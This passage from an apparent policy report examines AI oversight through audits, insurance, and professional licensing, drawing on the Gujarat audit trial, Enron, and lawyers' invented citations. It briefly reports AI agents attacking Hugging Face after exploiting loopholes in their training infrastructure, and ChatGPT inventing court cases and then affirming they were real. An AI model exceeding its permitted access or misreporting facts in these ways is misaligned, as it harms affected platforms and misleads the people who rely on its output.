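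These objections are much stronger against giving providers the final say than against asking them to check and report. A provider is well placed to confirm who is behind an order for 20,000 chips, and doing so takes little work because few customers place orders that large. A regulator should decide whether that customer may train the model, because it can hear both sides and is accountable to a court. The provider should be able to act alone in an emergency, such as a theft in progress, as long as it has to justify the decision to the regulator within a day or two.

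An AI provider needs to know which of its accounts keep essential services running. If a hacker takes over a water utility's AI agent and the account shows unusual activity, suspending the account may be right. But the provider should telephone the control room first, and somebody there has to know how to run the pumps without the agent.

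## Auditors and insurers

A water utility can tell the public that its AI agent is safe and that its staff could run the pumps without it, but residents cannot check either claim. An auditor can check both on their behalf, and an insurer that relies on the claims loses money if they turn out to be false.

Assurance means checking an AI system or an organisation against stated criteria and reporting the result to the people who rely on it. Developers do some of this themselves. An audit is the formal version, in which someone outside the team that built or runs the system examines it and signs an opinion.

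### An AI audit, step by step

The imaginary utility and its auditor begin by agreeing on a scope, which might include the agent's chlorine recommendations, the sensors that supply its data, the stop function and the operators who approve its requests. An audit that covers the agent but not the sensors could find no problems a week before a drifting sensor makes people ill. The utility usually proposes the scope and pays for the work, so it has good reason to keep the scope narrow, and the resulting audit can mislead people even if nobody lies.

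The auditor then needs criteria that the system can pass or fail, such as "the agent never recommends a dose below the legal minimum" rather than "the agent is trustworthy". Many companies use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A software company can meet it with sound procedures and records and still sell an agent that acts on readings from a broken sensor. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says that technical standards for AI systems, and for those who check them, are still developing. It cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

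Audits often stall because auditors can't get the evidence they need. According to the roadmap, an auditor may need a system's requirements, its inputs and outputs, the algorithm and its parameters, records of monitoring and changes, and documents on who manages it. Companies withhold these to protect trade secrets, because they put delivering the product first, or because they don't recognise the risk. Even if the utility opens its own logs to the auditor, it can't provide access to the developer's training data.

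An auditor working for one small utility has far less leverage over AI developers than a government does, and even governments struggle to get access to models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI, the UK government's testing institute, has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026 the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI regained access only after 17 days.

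After obtaining evidence, the auditor runs tests. If 3,000 simulated recommendations include no dangerous one, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, using a common rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials). But an agent that makes 50 recommendations a day makes about 18,000 a year, so this result is compatible with up to 18 dangerous recommendations a year. The result is also of little use to the utility if the simulation doesn't resemble the plant. Crick (2026) notes in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that the same system may run with different data, workflows and degrees of human oversight, and that users have to consider these differences when interpreting test results. In September, the UK's National Physical Laboratory asked for evidence on which testing problems its new Centre for AI Measurement should tackle first.

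Financial auditors give either "reasonable" assurance, stating that the accounts are right in all important respects, or "limited" assurance, stating only that they saw nothing to suggest otherwise. Limited assurance takes much less work. AI auditors can use the same two levels, and a reader who doesn't know the difference may mistake one for the other. The auditor's opinion also applies only to the version the auditor tested. If the developer updates the model the following week, a utility using the model has a signed opinion on a system it no longer runs. techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (2026) therefore recommends continuous monitoring in place of one-off assessments.

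Finally, someone has to decide who may rely on the report. The utility's board commissioned it, but a lender, an insurer and the residents may also act on it. In 1990 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held in *Caparo Industries v Dickman* that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to an investor who had relied on the accounts when buying its shares. An AI auditor can write a similar limit into its contract. A lender that lost money by relying on a careless opinion would then probably have no claim unless the contract entitled it to rely on the opinion, which auditors charge more for. The limit can't block claims from people made ill by the water, because the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 stops businesses from excluding liability for death or injury caused by their negligence. Residents would still have to prove that the auditor owed them a duty of care and that its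 carelessness led to their illness.

### The UK's plan for an assurance profession

The roadmap estimated that the UK's AI assurance market was worth about £1 billion in 2024, with more than 524 companies, but said the quality of what they sell is unclear. It considered three ways to improve it.

One option is to certify individual AI auditors. An organisation would examine them, or register them after checking their skills against professional standards. This needs courses and qualifications that barely exist, and the boundary between AI assurance and cybersecurity or data science is unclear.

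Another option is to certify processes, by giving a quality mark to a particular method such as a test for bias. Customers would then know what they were buying. But certification under the Common Criteria, a scheme for cybersecurity products, took six months to a year on average, and the cost put many firms off. A certified method is also slow to change, and customers might take the mark to mean that experts agree on the method when they don't.

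The government could also rely on accreditation. The national accreditation body, UKAS, would check that a firm is competent and impartial. In September 2025 UKAS reported that seven firms were close to being accredited to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, and that 12 more had applied. That standard covers how companies manage AI, so this accreditation wouldn't show that a firm can test an AI agent.

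The UK government chose to start with people because it judged the market too immature for the other two routes. It also thought it was too early to set up a regulated professional body.

In June 2026 it launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, led by BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, and chaired by Emma McGuigan. The other founding members are UKAS, the standards body BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and the computer scientist Wendy Hall. The trade association techUK leads an industry advisory group. The consortium has an initial term of one year, and BCS lists what it should deliver in that time:

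- a framework of the skills that AI assurance professionals need
- a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering people
- requirements on the information auditors should get
- recommendations on data standards and on fitting in with other countries' rules
- recommendations on how the profession should grow

techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) expects auditing to be the first specialism with its own certificate. There is little to show for the work so far. In September BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, spoke of helping to "build some of the foundations for this emerging profession", according to O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute*. At the end of November techUK still described the work as under way, and neither pointed to a finished code or framework. A voluntary code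 wouldn't give anyone the power to strike off a dishonest auditor, though a register might make that possible later.

For infrastructure, Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help set the requirements for auditors and that UKAS certify the firms that meet them, which would take AISI beyond its present remit. techUK more modestly suggests that infrastructure organisations reuse the same evidence, since most of them buy AI, and this could save a lot of money. If a hundred utilities buy the same agent, one thorough audit of it costs less than a hundred superficial ones, and each utility can spend its own money on checking its sensors and manual controls.

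### When the audited company pays

A skilled auditor may still sign a false opinion if honesty costs too much. Suppose an auditor earns $50,000 a year from the utility and expects to keep the contract for four more years if the opinion is clean. An honest negative opinion could cost the auditor $200,000 in future fees. If a false clean opinion would cost $2 million in fines and lost business if discovered, lying is more profitable whenever the chance of discovery is below 10%. The chance is probably much lower for a failure that might not happen for decades.

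Most auditors don't make this calculation, and few set out to lie. More often, the pressure leads them to accept a narrow audit scope or give the client the benefit of the doubt.

Financial auditors worked under the same pressure. In 2000 the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron was hiding debts in partnerships, some of which its own finance chief ran, and Andersen approved the accounts despite having one of the best reputations in the business to lose. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, long after the firm had collapsed.

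Before Enron collapsed, American audit firms mostly checked one another. Deloitte reviewed Andersen's quality controls in 2001 and passed them. For auditors of listed companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 replaced this peer review with oversight by a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB registers audit firms, writes standards, inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years, and can fine or bar them. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee. The act also banned auditors from selling bookkeeping and most consulting to the companies they audit, made the lead partner rotate after five years, and required a committee of independent directors to hire the auditor.

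Inspections seem to help. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies, some from countries that allowed PCAOB inspections and some from countries that refused them. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. These are signs of stricter auditing, but they don't measure how much fraud was prevented.

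The act didn't end the conflict, since the company still pays its auditor and can replace it. In 2023 the PCAOB's inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors pick many of the riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, and a poorly supported opinion may still be correct. Inspection is also less effective if auditors know which audits will be checked, because they then only need to do those well. KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from people it had hired from the board, and paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

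### The Gujarat trial

A trial in Gujarat, India, went further and took away the company's power to choose and pay its auditor. Since 1996, industrial plants there with a high potential to pollute had hired private auditors to measure air and water pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes seemingly strict rules: four-person teams with science and engineering degrees, recertification every two years, a limit of three years with the same plant, and the threat of losing certification for inaccurate reports.

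Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost around 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements. According to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, auditors reported particulate pollution above the limit at 7% of plants, when the true figure was 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, but independent checks found only 19% in that range.

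Of 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, the researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 in the old one. Under the new system:

- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant
- engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within days
- in the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on their accuracy

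Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once. They knew how to measure pollution, but they reported more accurately at the plants in the new system.

The plants' pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (28%, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*). The dirtiest plants made the biggest cuts. They had the most to fear, because the regulator could shut a plant down or cut off its electricity and reserved those penalties for the worst offenders.

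In a separate part of the experiment, Duflo and colleagues raised government inspections at some plants from about 1.4 to 3.1 a year. The regulator sent those plants more than twice as many citations. Pollution fell by perhaps half as much as under the audit reform, a change too small to distinguish from chance in a preliminary analysis. The researchers thought there were too many steps between an inspection and the threat of a penalty.

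The trial was limited in that it introduced all the changes together, so its results cannot show whether random assignment, the fixed fee or the repeat checks mattered most. Textile plants made up 91% of the sample, and around 30% of plants in both groups submitted no audit. The new system cost roughly $580 more per plant each year, while Duflo and colleagues valued the pollution reductions at about $7,275. They called both figures tentative and could not rule out that society had gained nothing overall. The results still convinced Gujarat to adopt random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that gives regulators and auditors no say in the assignments.

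The result raises doubts about the UK's plan, because Gujarat's auditors were already certified and still lied. The consortium's code of ethics is meant to include standards of independence, but clients would still be paying their auditors.

Copying the reform for AI would mean charging developers and deployers a fee, assigning auditors at random from a list and sending a second team to repeat one audit in five. The auditor in the earlier calculation would then have almost nothing to gain from pleasing the utility, so even a small chance of being caught would keep it honest. The reform would be harder to apply to AI than to pollution, because pollution can be measured against a legal limit, while two honest auditors may disagree about whether an agent is safe. Few firms can examine the most advanced models, so choosing among them at random would make little difference. A regulator could begin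 with checks that a second team can repeat exactly, such as whether the stop command clears every queued task.

### How an insurer sets a premium

Insurers have a different reason to want accurate information, since they pay when they get the risk wrong. In simple form,

premium = chance of a loss × size of the loss + expenses + margin

If a utility's AI agent has a 1% chance a year of causing a $1 million loss, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. The insurer adds $3,000 for expenses and a $2,000 margin to cover profit and the cost of keeping money in reserve for bad years, so the annual premium is $15,000.

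Selling a thousand policies is fairly safe for the insurer, although selling only one would be a gamble. The insurer collects $15 million in premiums, spends $3 million on expenses and expects ten claims totaling $10 million, which leaves a margin of $2,000 a policy. If the failures are independent, it will see more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500, so $20 million is enough to cover the claims in nearly any year. Premiums supply $12 million of that after expenses, and investors supply the other $8 million. If the investors want 8% a year for putting their money at risk, they cost the insurer $640 a policy, which the margin easily covers.

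That calculation fails if all thousand utilities run the same model and the 1% is the chance that a hidden flaw hits them all in the same year. Each utility's expected loss is still $10,000, but the insurer faces no claims in most years and a thousand in a bad one, totaling $1 billion. To be sure of paying, it would need about $917 million from investors on top of its premiums, which at 8% costs about $73 million a year. The premium would have to rise to around $86,000, which hardly anyone would pay to cover an expected loss of $10,000.

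When customers' failures come from a shared model, each new policy an insurer sells adds another $1 million to its losses in the worst year. If the failures were independent, selling more policies would make the yearly total easier to predict.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurance analytics firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of that. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within hours, but a flaw in a widely used AI model might take much longer to find.

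An insurer can limit its exposure by capping how much cover it sells to users of any one model. It then has to know which model each customer's software depends on, and the customer may not know either. It can also pass some of the risk to reinsurers, who insure insurers, but they may already hold the same risk from several other insurers. In the nuclear industry, insurers pool their capital and governments cap operators' liability. Insurers can also refuse to cover AI at all.

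### What insurers cover and exclude in 2026

Until recently, most business liability policies didn't mention AI, so they may have covered harm from AI by default. Insurers call this "silent" cover and dislike it because they never charged for it. The law firm Fenwick compares it with cyber risk, where insurers replaced silent cover with exclusions and then offered separate cyber policies.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the analytics company Verisk, writes standard policy wordings that many insurers use. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Insurers had asked Verisk for ways to handle this new risk, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A 2025 exclusion from the insurer Berkley was broader. Carrier Management (2026)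 describes all four exclusions.

| Exclusion | Type of policy | What the insurer no longer covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO CG 40 47 | General liability | Injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (such as libel) arising out of generative AI |
| ISO CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| ISO CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
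| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' liability, professional errors, fiduciary liability | Claims over almost any use or development of AI, including a failure to spot AI content from someone else |

If the water utility's agent cut the chlorine and people fell ill, a general liability policy with the first exclusion would probably not pay their claims. The same policy might pay if an older control program had made the same mistake, because the exclusion applies only to generative AI. Lawyers could argue for years over whether the illness arose out of AI if a sensor had drifted and an operator had approved the cut. In a Claims Journal article that Carrier Management republished in July, Alana McMullin, a partner at the law firm Lathrop GPM, said no leading case yet showed how courts would read these exclusions.

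It was also unclear how many insurers were using the AI exclusions. McMullin had seen more insurers file the ISO forms with state regulators, a step towards using them, but expected the real numbers to emerge only as customers renewed their policies. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, didn't know the number either. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reported that insurers had moved from "discussing to implementing" exclusions. Lam defends the exclusions by arguing that an insurer who can't exclude AI might turn the customer away altogether.

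Fenwick found exclusions more common than policies that expressly cover AI, but some insurers do offer such policies. Since 2018, Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has covered AI products that perform worse than their makers promised. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from faulty AI tools such as chatbots. McMullin expects some insurers to cover AI risks that their competitors exclude, and to charge extra for doing so.

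Insurers will have little to base the price on. A study by the broker Gallagher, cited by Carrier Management, found a 978% rise in AI-related lawsuits between 2021 and 2025. McMullin says most of the litigation so far has concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and securities. Data like these might help insurers price a libel policy for a chatbot, but they are of little use for pricing cover for contaminated water.

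### Can insurers act as private regulators?

Many people hope that insurers will make AI safer by inspecting customers and charging careless ones more. A similar approach worked in the nineteenth century, when New England mill owners formed mutual insurance companies that inspected members' factories and required protection against fire. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers can sometimes regulate better than governments, because they collect more data and lose money when they are wrong.

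The best evidence for this comes from underground fuel tanks, which can leak into drinking water. Michigan used to pay for cleanups from a state fund. When the fund closed, petrol stations had to rely on private insurers, who charged more for riskier tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) estimated that the change reduced leaks by more than 20%.

Insurers that cover company directors, however, did almost nothing to monitor how the companies behaved, according to *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), for which Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed insurers, brokers and their customers. The insurers were competing for customers who didn't want to be monitored. An insurer that pays to find out which safeguards work also can't stop its rivals from copying what it learns.

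Fuel tanks were unusually well suited to insurance. Leaks were common enough for insurers to price the risk, an inspector could see a tank's age and material, and federal law required owners to be able to pay for a cleanup. AI agents in utilities could become similarly insurable if small failures are frequent and utilities report them. An insurer could then, for example, charge $15,000 to a utility with a fixed minimum dose in its controller and $25,000 to one without. techUK wrote in June that insurers already consider assurance when deciding on cover, though it gave no figure for how often, and some of its members sell assurance.

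An insurer pays only up to its policy limit, so it has no financial stake in the damage above that limit, which can be most of the damage in the largest harms. For example, a failure at a company insured for $10 million might do $500 million of damage, and a safeguard costing $1 million a year might cut the annual chance of that failure from 2% to 1%. The safeguard would prevent $5 million of damage a year on average but save the insurer only $100,000, so the insurer has no reason to insist on it. An insurer that excludes AI entirely has no reason even to ask about safeguards. The exclusions of 2026 are therefore strong evidence that insurers can't be counted on to regulate AI, at least for now.

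Compulsory insurance would bring in those who would otherwise go without it, as it does with car owners, but only if insurers were willing to sell it. They would probably cover ordinary failures at single sites, but probably not a flaw in a model that thousands of customers share. A government that required cover for such flaws might have to provide some of it, and would then want its own inspectors.

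Insurers could be more useful as the auditor's client. If an insurer relies on a false report, it has to pay the resulting claims, so it has more reason than the audited company to want the truth. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup that launched publicly in 2025, offers a safety standard for AI agents, audits against it, and insurance for agents that pass. This arrangement removes part of the conflict of interest that ruined Andersen, but a company that sells policies also gains when more customers pass. Before a regulator relies on such an audit, it should find out how much the insurer would have to pay if the audit were wrong.

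## Doctors, lawyers, accountants and engineers: licences, codes and named responsible persons

A licensing body can stop an engineer from repeating a mistake elsewhere, because the work is illegal without a licence. An insurer can't do this, though it can charge the utility more after the mistake. American states generally require a licensed professional engineer to approve the plans for a water treatment plant and put their name and seal on the drawings before the utility can build it.

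### How a licence enforces a duty

An American engineer who wants a professional engineer's seal normally needs an accredited degree, about four years of experience and passes in two exams. The engineer then has to follow a code. Members of the National Society of Professional Engineers must hold public safety "paramount". If someone overrules their judgement in a way that endangers life or property, they must tell their employer or client and any other appropriate authority.

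Discipline usually starts with a complaint. In the UK, anyone can complain about a doctor to the General Medical Council, which investigates and sends serious cases to a separate tribunal. The tribunal can restrict the doctor's work, suspend them or strike them off the register, and the doctor can appeal to a court. Sharma (2025), a law professor at Fordham University, lists milder penalties that American medical boards also use, such as retraining, fines and monitored probation.

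In 1981 two walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the same steel rods. The fabricator proposed hanging the lower walkway from the upper one instead, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections, and the engineers approved the change without recalculating. The senior engineer argued that others were responsible for that part of the work. As Sharma recounts, a committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers held that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it. Missouri's licensing authorities revoked two engineers' licences.

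That rule is harsh, but it prevents the problem of many hands by deciding in advance who is responsible for the whole structure. It is also fairer than a moral crumple zone, because the engineer can withhold the seal until the calculations are done.

Licence holders are also in a stronger position to refuse an employer's order. An employer can replace an unlicensed programmer who refuses with someone who will comply, but a licensed engineer's replacement must also hold a licence and would risk the same penalty. American lawyers' professional rules explicitly hold junior lawyers responsible for violations that a partner ordered, unless it was arguable whether the order broke the rules and the partner's answer was reasonable.

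Someone who refuses can still be fired. Roger Balla, a company lawyer in Illinois, learned in 1985 that his employer planned to sell kidney dialysis equipment that didn't meet federal rules. He told the company's president that he would do whatever was necessary to stop the sale, and the president fired him. In 1991 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that Balla couldn't sue over his dismissal, partly because it thought legal protection was unnecessary when his profession's rules already obliged him to report the danger.

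Whether fear of discipline outweighs fear of dismissal depends on how often the licensing body acts. Suppose refusing would cost an engineer $75,000 in lost pay, and losing her licence would cost her $1.5 million over her career. If she cared only about money, she would refuse only when complying carried more than a 5% chance of losing the licence. With many boards, the chance is probably well below that. Sharma, who favours licensing, concedes that American medical boards lack the resources to monitor doctors and that the public often finds the boards' discipline slow, secretive and soft.

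The evidence that licensing makes people safer is mixed. Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020) studied American midwifery laws from 1900 to 1940 and estimated that requiring a licence cut maternal deaths by roughly 7%. Chiara Farronato and colleagues (2020) found that, in an online marketplace for home repairs, stricter state licensing went with higher prices, but customers were no more satisfied. Buyers of AI systems are closer to the position of a woman in labour in 1910, who couldn't judge whether her midwife knew how to prevent infection, than to that of a homeowner, who can usually tell whether a tap still drips.

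### Lawyers and invented citations

Law was the first profession to punish many of its members over AI. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury suit against an airline, two lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and been told that they were. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had stood by the citations after the other side questioned them.

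In July 2024, the American Bar Association issued an ethics opinion that applied lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers must understand a tool's limits, protect clients' secrets, supervise staff who use it and check its output. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task, so a lawyer who uses AI to suggest questions for a witness can check less than one who uses it to cite law to a judge.

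The penalties have grown. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations, including a senior lawyer who had put his name to the filings without checking them. She reasoned that fines and embarrassment weren't deterring people. A month earlier, the High Court in London dealt with a claim that cited 45 cases, 18 of which didn't exist. The judges warned that lawyers could face contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, referral to the police. They also said that guidance alone was not enough, and that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers had to take practical steps to make sure people followed it.

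By the end of 2025 a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred decisions about material that AI had invented. This suggests that a well-known rule, backed by penalties that courts do impose, still leaves plenty of careless work. It doesn't prove that sanctions have failed, because many more lawyers were using AI by then. Invented citations are among the easiest AI errors to catch, since opposing lawyers are paid to look for them.

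Lawyers can also do safety work unrelated to their own use of AI. Radzaj (2026), in *What lawyers can do for AI safety*, suggests that they draft standards, design ways of monitoring developers and protect employees who report safety failures. Radzaj, a barrister, thinks AI safety lacks political will rather than research. Lawyers can probably contribute most by protecting these employees, as Balla's case suggests.

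### Rules for doctors and accountants

Health regulators have moved more slowly. In April 2026 the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the regulators of the UK's health and care professions, published *Who is responsible?*, about a workshop with regulators, patients and others. Participants discussed how far a professional should rely on an AI recommendation, and who should be held responsible when a bad recommendation harms a patient.

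On 17 September the Professional Standards Authority, ten regulators and an alliance of 28 accredited registers promised to write common principles for the professional use of AI. According to ICT&health's *UK health regulators unite on professional use of AI*, these bodies cover doctors, nurses, pharmacists, dentists and social workers, among others, and want to avoid different rules for different professions. Common rules would matter on a hospital ward, where a doctor, a nurse and a pharmacist may all act on the same AI recommendation. The bodies named over-reliance on AI and the erosion of professional judgement among the risks, but they haven't yet published the principles.

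A week before the joint statement, the government published *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the report of a commission set up by the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA. The commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% disagreed that the existing rules were sufficient. Respondents chose to take part, so they may be more worried than most.

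The commission wanted professionals to be competent in the technologies they use at work and to remain able to challenge AI outputs. It also wanted separate responsibilities for developers, manufacturers, healthcare providers and practitioners, so that front-line clinicians don't take the blame by default, according to Fitness to Practise News' *AI healthcare regulation report highlights need for professional standards and clear accountability* (2026). CSP (2026), the UK's society of physiotherapists, reported in October that the government would accept all 44 recommendations. The reforms will be tested when a tribunal first judges a doctor who followed a bad AI recommendation because the hospital had allowed only four minutes per patient.

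The international code of ethics for accountants already requires those who intend to use the output of technology to decide whether it is suitable for the purpose. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), which writes the code, added this rule in revisions that took effect in December 2024. In July 2026 its staff released guidance on the ethical threats that emerging technologies can create or make worse, and IESBA (2026) said its next publication would deal with AI specifically. Buttery (2026), in *IESBA issues snapshot on the ethical implications of using technology, including AI*, adds that technology can obscure who is accountable and threaten an auditor's independence. The UK's accountancy bodies went further in June with CCAB's *Draft Statement to the Profession on Use of AI* (2026), which covers AI agents and describes some of the risks as new in "scale, speed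 and opacity".

In a 2026 survey by the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) of 1,178 people in 135 countries, 61% named AI as a leading ethical concern, up from 32% in 2024. Umesh (2026), in *AI emerges as leading ethical concern for accountants, ACCA survey finds*, calls AI their primary concern, but respondents must have been able to choose more than one, because 43% named ethical leadership and 39% ethical culture. Concern may have grown because more accountants now use AI, and the survey doesn't measure how often they have gone wrong by relying on it. ACCA's head of ethics said that members wanted tools and support to apply their principles, not more rules.

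### Can practitioners check a tool they can't inspect?

All of these rules require practitioners to use their own judgement, but a doctor can't examine a model's training data and wouldn't learn much from its code. She can check only the output, and some outputs are much easier to check than others.

| What the AI tool does | What the practitioner can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Cites a case for a lawyer | Whether the case exists and supports the argument | Better cases that the tool left out |
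| Flags suspicious payments for an accountant | Each flagged payment | Frauds it failed to flag |
| Marks a possible tumour for a radiologist | The marked area, and the rest of the scan if there is time | How often it misses tumours in patients like these |
| Sizes a beam for an engineer | The beam's strength, with a separate calculation | A load that nobody told it about |
| Recommends a chlorine dose to an operator | The dose, against a second sensor | A fault that affects both sensors |

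In every row, the practitioner can more easily check what the tool produced than find what it missed. To find the omissions, the accountant would have to search all the payments again, which is the work the tool was meant to save.

Experts can miss even visible errors. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, all groups classified about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists got about 20% right and the most experienced about 45%. The most experienced could see the scan and knew how to read it, but a wrong suggestion still changed what most of them decided. Reading the scan before seeing the suggestion would probably help, but it would save less time.

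A single practitioner can't learn much about a tool's reliability from her own cases. Say a radiologist reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year and 35 of those women have cancer. A good tool might miss 10% of the cancers, or about four, and a poor one 20%, or seven. She couldn't tell the two tools apart after a year, and she might not hear about some of the misses until much later. Twenty hospitals with 20 such radiologists each could tell them apart by pooling their results, because of the 14,000 cancers they would see in a year, the good tool would miss about 1,400 and the poor one 2,800.

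Hospitals, regulators and manufacturers should monitor a tool's error rate, because they can pool cases. The practitioner's duty should be to report errors, stay able to work without the tool, and refuse a tool when nobody can show her how it performed on similar patients. Refusing would have been right early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Sharma cites a review of 62 AI models for diagnosing or assessing Covid from chest scans, which found none fit for clinical use, although one system was already running in 16 hospitals.

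### The proposal to license AI engineers

The doctors who used those tools could have lost their licences for gross carelessness, but the people who built them generally were not licensed. Sharma proposes a federal licence for engineers who build commercial AI products. Applicants would need a degree that included safety and ethics. A board of engineers and members of the public would define what counts as AI engineering, write technical standards and discipline members of the profession. Injured people could sue an engineer for malpractice, meaning work below the profession's standard, and employers would probably pay for malpractice insurance.

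She would also introduce something like the Hyatt Regency rule, making whoever gives final approval to an AI product responsible for all of it, from the choice of training data to the last safety tests. At the developer that trained the water utility's model, one engineer would have to sign before release and could refuse if the tests were incomplete. This would be difficult because, as Mittelstadt points out, no single person fully understands such a system. The signing engineer would need to rely on signed statements from colleagues, as structural engineers rely on a soil report.

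In September 2026, Emma Logan of BCS called for AI development to professionalise, citing the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to O'Sullivan, about 700 of 1,200 agents joined in after finding loopholes in their training infrastructure. Logan added that four in five BCS members wanted recognised ethics training or certification. Members may be much less willing to accept a tribunal that could revoke their certification.

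Gosier (2026) interviewed Sharma in October for *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers*. Sharma said a professional code would let engineers dissent from an order without having to resign. But she also called professionalisation "not a quick fix", and emphasised more than she had before the value of letting engineers from different companies meet and share what they know.

Her 2025 scheme has a serious gap. It would exempt research laboratories and open-source contributors because they aren't building products for the public, much as a medical researcher in a laboratory isn't treating patients. But an AI agent can do damage before anyone sells it, as happened in the Hugging Face attack. If a developer could call its training runs research, the licence wouldn't cover the work where some of the worst accidents might begin. A better boundary would depend on what the system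 can do and what it can reach, whether or not it has customers.

Software engineers in the United States have been offered a licence before, but very few wanted one. Texas began licensing them in 1998, and a national exam in software engineering followed in 2013. The exam board discontinued the exam in 2019, after 81 people had taken it. Most American states let manufacturers' employees practise engineering without a licence, so software companies had no need to hire licence holders. An AI licence would fail in the same way unless the law required a licence holder's signature for some important act, such as releasing a powerful model.

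### Does reading a code change anything?

An oath or a code of ethics would be much easier to introduce than a licence. Suskind (2025), a surgeon whose son had just recited the medical oath, argues for an equivalent in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say*. The best-known test of whether a code of ethics affects software developers had discouraging results.

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code of the ACM, a computing society, on 63 students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company had strong ethical standards, and showed the others a short version of the code with a link to the full text. Everyone then chose what to do in 11 situations,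 mostly based on real dilemmas, such as whether to report a problem or how much data to collect about users. The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, for students or professionals.

The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. On one question about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who had seen the code chose a particular option, compared with 50% of those who had not. Even that gap was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running 11 tests. In other fields, several earlier studies found that codes reduced unethical choices, while others found no effect.

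One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to pollute less when they detected an official test. The published counts imply that 42 of the 105 professionals were willing to build software that evades a test, including 43% of those who had seen the code of ethics and 38% of the rest. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen case afterwards, and none of them were willing to build the software. McNamara and colleagues suggest that stories of real consequences may influence developers more than principles do. That is plausible, but the students were not randomly assigned to learn about the case, and those who follow such news may already have been more careful.

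The experiment tested the effect of reading a code for a few minutes, with no penalty for ignoring it. A licensed engineer learns the code for an exam, works among people who know it, and can lose her livelihood for breaking it. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against a voluntary oath than against licensing.

### Employers, missing methods and borders

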